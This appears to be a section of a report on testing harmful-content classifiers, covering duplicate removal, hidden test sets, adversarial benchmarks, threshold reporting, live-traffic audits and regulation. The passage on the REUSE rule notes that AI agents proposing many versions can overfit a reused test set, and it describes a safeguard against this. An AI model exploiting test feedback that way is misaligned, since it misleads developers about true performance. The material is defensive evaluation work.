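Removing near-duplicates takes little effort and should come first. Developers need a looser rule than exact matching, such as a limit on how many five-word sequences two texts may share. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) found no exact copies of HateCheck's sentences in their dataset, but found 21 once they ignored capitals and punctuation. Exact matching would also miss scam messages that reuse a template with a different name or amount.

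Real traffic also contains repeats, so the cleaned score can be too low. Suppose a filter catches 99% of threats copied from its training data and 60% of new ones. If 40% of the threats in real traffic are copies, its recall will be about 76%. A test without copies would give 60%, and a test with 80% copies would give 91%. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting the two recalls separately, because the share of copies is easy to measure later.

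A hidden test set prevents developers from training on the examples or writing a rule for each mistake. It can also be useful years later. Watawana and colleagues could show how far depression classifiers fell short of their published scores only because a competition's organisers had withheld the labels for 47 interviews. But outsiders can't look for errors in a hidden set. Organisers could publish each set when they retire it, so others could check the old results without affecting the new ones.

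Replacing the test set regularly also keeps it closer to current traffic, but takes a lot of reading when harmful texts are rare. At a base rate of 1%, organisers would have to read about 50,000 random messages to find 500 threats. Many will search for likely threats instead, and a classifier can then score well by detecting the search terms.

Organisers who can't afford new labels can limit what developers learn from the existing ones, for example with the Ladder or the reusable holdout. This matters most when the developer is an AI agent, which can try hundreds of versions.

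### REUSE, a rule for accepting improvements

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE for agents that keep testing new versions of a system on the same examples. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent proposes up to K new versions, using separate development data and the decisions from earlier rounds.
2. For each version, the program counts the test examples that the new version gets right and the current one gets wrong (n₊), and those where the reverse is true (n₋).
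3. It calculates the probability of getting at least n₊ heads in n₊ + n₋ tosses of a fair coin.
4. If this probability is below a strict limit, the version passes. The program accepts the passing version with the largest gain, or keeps the current system if none passes.
5. The agent learns only which version, if any, the program accepted.

The limit in round t, after p earlier acceptances, is half of

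δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the risk of ever accepting a version that is no better, usually 5%, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. The other half of δ goes towards a lower limit on how large the improvement is.

The agent's proposals can depend on the test set only through the earlier decisions. With p acceptances, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible series of decisions. Each series leads to particular proposals, which the program can treat as if the agent had chosen them in advance. The rule therefore divides the permitted error among all the possible series, much as Dwork and colleagues count every classifier an analyst might have ended up with. The remaining factors in the formula divide the error among the rounds, the possible numbers of acceptances, and the K versions in the current round.

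For example, suppose the agent submits one version at a time to a test of 2,000 messages, and the new and current filters differ in correctness on 100 of them. In the first round, the new filter must be right on at least 63 of those 100 to be accepted, a lead of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy. In the twentieth round, after three acceptances, it must be right on at least 79, a lead of 2.9 points.

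Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted version is better on the population that the test examples came from. They then compared REUSE with seven other rules on a task that involved no text, predicting forest type from 54 measurements. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers checked every accepted version on 50,000 examples that no rule could use. An accepted version counts as a false promotion if it did no better on those examples than the version it replaced. The table covers five of the eight rules, with 30 runs for each size of test set.

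| Rule for accepting a version | False promotions, 2,000 test examples | Final gain in accuracy | False promotions, 10,000 test examples | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain, building on one of the four best versions | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.7 points | 59 of 410 (14.4%) | 6.9 points |
| Any gain, building on the current version | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.0 points | 71 of 426 (16.7%) | 7.2 points |
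| A separate 5% significance test for each version | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.5 points | 3 of 243 (1.2%) | 7.2 points |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 38 | 2.4 points | 0 of 194 | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.0 points | 0 of 177 | 7.2 points |

REUSE made no false promotions, although zero out of 97 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Dividing the 5% equally also produced none, even though that rule doesn't account for the agent adapting to earlier scores, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE's extra protection against adaptation was needed.

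The comparison also favours REUSE because only its agent screened versions on 20,000 development examples before submitting them to the test. Sun and colleagues tried a variant that went to the test set in every round. It made no false promotions either, but on the smaller test set it accepted only 30 versions in 30 runs, compared with 97 for REUSE. Much of REUSE's progress probably came from the screening.

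False promotions did little harm to the final result. Accepting any gain over the current version led to as much real improvement as REUSE did, and a test set of 2,000 examples overstated that improvement by only 0.4 points. This fits the evidence from Kaggle that ordinary reuse inflates scores slightly. REUSE is more useful to a developer who has to justify each change than to one who only wants the best final filter.

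It would also be hard to apply to rare harms. Suppose a test set contains 100 threats and two filters differ on five of them. The new filter can't pass on recall even if it catches all five and the old one misses them, because the probability of that happening by chance is 3.1%, the same as five heads in five coin tosses, and the limit is at most 0.6%. Even if it missed nothing the old filter caught, it would need to catch at least eight threats that the old filter missed. Overall accuracy would be easier to test, but a filter could then pass by raising fewer false alarms while missing more threats.

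### Testing on other sources and later texts

In most measured cases, protecting the test set removes only a small part of the gap between test and deployment performance. Scores often fall further when the test data come from a different source or period than the training data. Prompt classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUC in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests, and one hate-speech classifier lost 17 points of macro F1 when Jin and colleagues split its data by date.

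Whole-source and chronological splits need no new labels, only records of where and when each text appeared and who wrote it. Dataset builders often discard these records, so keeping them may be the easiest improvement. Developers can also combine the two splits by training on older texts from some sources and testing on newer texts from the others.

A split tests a method of building classifiers rather than the classifier that is deployed. Developers usually train the final version on all their data, including the parts they held out, so they have no data left to test it on. The final version may do better than the split test results because it had more training data, or worse if the traffic resembles none of the sources.

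External validation tests the finished classifier, which makes it the better evidence for a buyer. But one outside site is not enough to show how much results vary. Among the hospital classifiers described earlier, the change in score at a second hospital ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of one. A developer with access to three hospitals should publish a separate result for each, since an average could hide one where the classifier fails. A hospital can also test the classifier on a few hundred of its own notes before using it.

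### Dynamic benchmarks

Unlike these tests, a dynamic benchmark involves people trying to defeat the classifier. They write examples that it gets wrong, the developers train a new classifier on those examples, and the writers then try to defeat the new one.

Vidgen and colleagues did this for hate speech in four rounds, starting with a RoBERTa model trained on nearly 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Over four months, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries, and other annotators checked the labels. From the second round on, half the entries were slightly edited versions of other entries, changed so that the correct label reversed, for example by negating an attack on Muslims.

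| Round | What the annotators wrote | Entries that fooled the current model | Current model's macro F1 on that round's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything they thought would fool the model | 54.7% | 44.8 |
| 2 | Examples aimed at weaknesses known from earlier research | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| 3 | Examples inspired by real hateful posts | 27.8% | 77.0 |
| 4 | The same, with each annotator concentrating on one group | 27.7% | 76.0 |

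The models became harder to fool even though the annotators were gaining experience. Part of the drop in successful attempts after the first round may have occurred because the annotators made the small edits without seeing the model's answers. But the later models also did better on identical examples. On the fourth round's test set, macro F1 was 60.9 for the first model and 76.0 for the last. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but this gain is less impressive because the list of weaknesses for the second round covered much the same ground as HateCheck.

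The annotators' habits were also a problem. In the second round, the model did well on a random split but worse on entries by annotators who had contributed no training data. From then on, Vidgen and colleagues took about half of each test set from such annotators.

The main objection to dynamic benchmarks is that their examples can drift away from real traffic. Annotators are trying to beat a particular model, and some of the second-round entries were unrealistic as a result. About 54% of the dataset is hateful, far more than in ordinary traffic. In the fourth round, the model missed 31.7% of the hateful entries and wrongly flagged 23.7% of the harmless ones. Those rates almost certainly don't apply to ordinary traffic, because few ordinary posts resemble hate speech as closely as the annotators' harmless entries did. If the rates did apply to traffic with 1% hate, fewer than 3% of the model's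 flags would be correct.

The published scores partly support the objection. A model trained only on first-round entries scored 92.2 on the first round's test set but 47.7 on the third's, where the annotators had started from real hateful posts. Adding the first-round entries to the public datasets raised the third-round score only from 66.1 to 67.2, and including each of those entries five times lowered it to 62.9. Results improved once the training data also included the second round.

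Dynamic benchmarks are good for finding weaknesses, but they can't estimate how a filter will do in use, because how often writers fool it depends on their skill and how long they try. To measure evasion, developers could report how many attempts a skilled writer needs per success. They could use a random sample of traffic to measure everything else.

### Reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate

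Even a good test can produce a misleading figure if the developers report only F1 or accuracy. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful, with the rate set at a level the organisation can tolerate. Suppose one filter catches 90% of threats with a false-positive rate of 5%, and another catches 80% with a rate of 1%. Nobody can tell from these numbers which is better. If the developers set both thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 0.5%, they might find that the first filter catches 55% of threats and the second 72%.

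The next step is to convert the result to the base rate expected in use. If 1% of messages are threats, a million messages contain 10,000 threats and 990,000 harmless messages. The second filter would catch 7,200 threats and raise 4,950 false alarms, a precision of 59%. A company can then check whether its review team could handle that many flagged messages. It should also repeat the calculation for a lower and a higher base rate, because the true rate is rarely known before launch.

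Measuring such a low false-positive rate takes many harmless messages. With 1,000 of them, the developers would expect five false alarms, and a count of five is compatible with a true rate from 0.16% to 1.2%. Precision could then be anything from 38% to 82%. With 100,000 harmless messages, the precision range would narrow to 57% to 61%, if the recall figure is exact.

Before launch, the company can measure the false alarm rate by running the filter on 100,000 live messages without acting on its flags. The filter would flag about 1,200, and reviewers would read only those to count the false alarms. Nearly all the other messages are harmless, so the total number of harmless messages is known closely enough to calculate the rate. This trial also uses the right mix of topics and sources, although it can't show how senders will respond once the filter acts on its flags.

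Developers must choose the threshold on one set of messages and report the result on another. If they use the same messages for both, they are tuning the threshold to the test set, and the false-positive rate in use will tend to be higher than the published one.

### Auditing live traffic

Once the filter is in use, counting what it misses is the hard part. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages in a month, of which 10,000 are harmful. The filter flags 20,000 messages, 9,000 of them harmful. Its precision is 45%, its recall is 90%, and its false-positive rate is 11,000/990,000, or about 1.1%.

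The auditors have to estimate the number of harmful messages. For precision, they can read 1,000 random flagged messages, which gives a margin of error of about three points. For recall, they also have to find the 1,000 harmful messages among the 980,000 that the filter let through, about one in 980.

A random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages would contain about three misses. Each miss would represent about 327 unflagged messages (980,000/3,000), so the auditors would estimate 980 misses and a recall of 90.2%. This estimate is close to the true recall only by luck, since a sample with no misses would give 100% and one with six would give 82%. With three misses, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 76% to 98%.

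Most misses are likely to score just below the filter's threshold, so the auditors can do better by reading a larger share of the messages in that range and then correcting for the uneven sampling. In this example, 900 of the 1,000 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages.

| Unflagged messages | Total | Misses (unknown to the auditors) | Messages read | Misses found, on average | Weight of each miss |
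|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 45 | 20 |
| All the others | 960,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 480 |

The weight is the number of messages in the group divided by the number read. If the auditors find 45 misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, they estimate 45 × 20 = 900 misses and a recall of 9,000/9,900, or 91%. Without the weights, they would conclude from 45 misses in 3,000 messages that 1.5% of all unflagged messages were harmful, and would estimate recall at 38%.

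The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 570 with the random sample to about 250. A purely random sample would need to be about five times as large to match that.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. The auditors found no misses among 2,000 messages, but a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, there would be 1,440 misses among 960,000 messages, and recall could be as low as 79%. To rule this out, the auditors would have to read more low-scoring messages. If they read 9,600 and found one miss, the corresponding lower limit on recall would be about 87%.

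A reviewer's mistakes also affect the estimate more in this group. A reviewer who wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful would report about two false misses among the 2,000, which would add 960 to the estimate. A second person should therefore check every miss found there.

The auditors shouldn't concentrate too heavily on messages near the threshold, because messages from people who have learned to evade the filter may score very low. If 1,000 more harmful messages scored far below the threshold, recall would fall from 90% to about 82%, and the auditors would find about two of those 1,000. User reports can help auditors search for new tactics, but they aren't a random sample of harmful messages, so the auditors can't simply add them to the estimate.

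Audits cost money every month, and reviewers have to read private or distressing messages. Fraud is harder to audit because a message that looks harmless may turn out weeks later to be part of a scam. A bank would need to match its sample with later complaints before calculating recall.

### Legal duties to validate and monitor

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale (European Commission, *Article 72*). Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

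Those underlying requirements don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. A social media company's ordinary hate-speech filter doesn't obviously belong to any of those fields.

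In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes validation as generally happening before a model's first use and mentions testing on data from outside the training sample and from later periods. It also covers comparing a model's output with real outcomes and monitoring whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Under the guidance, banks should also check models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret.

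The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. It would normally cover a bank's BERT-based fraud classifier, but not a keyword filter or a guard model that generates its verdict as text.
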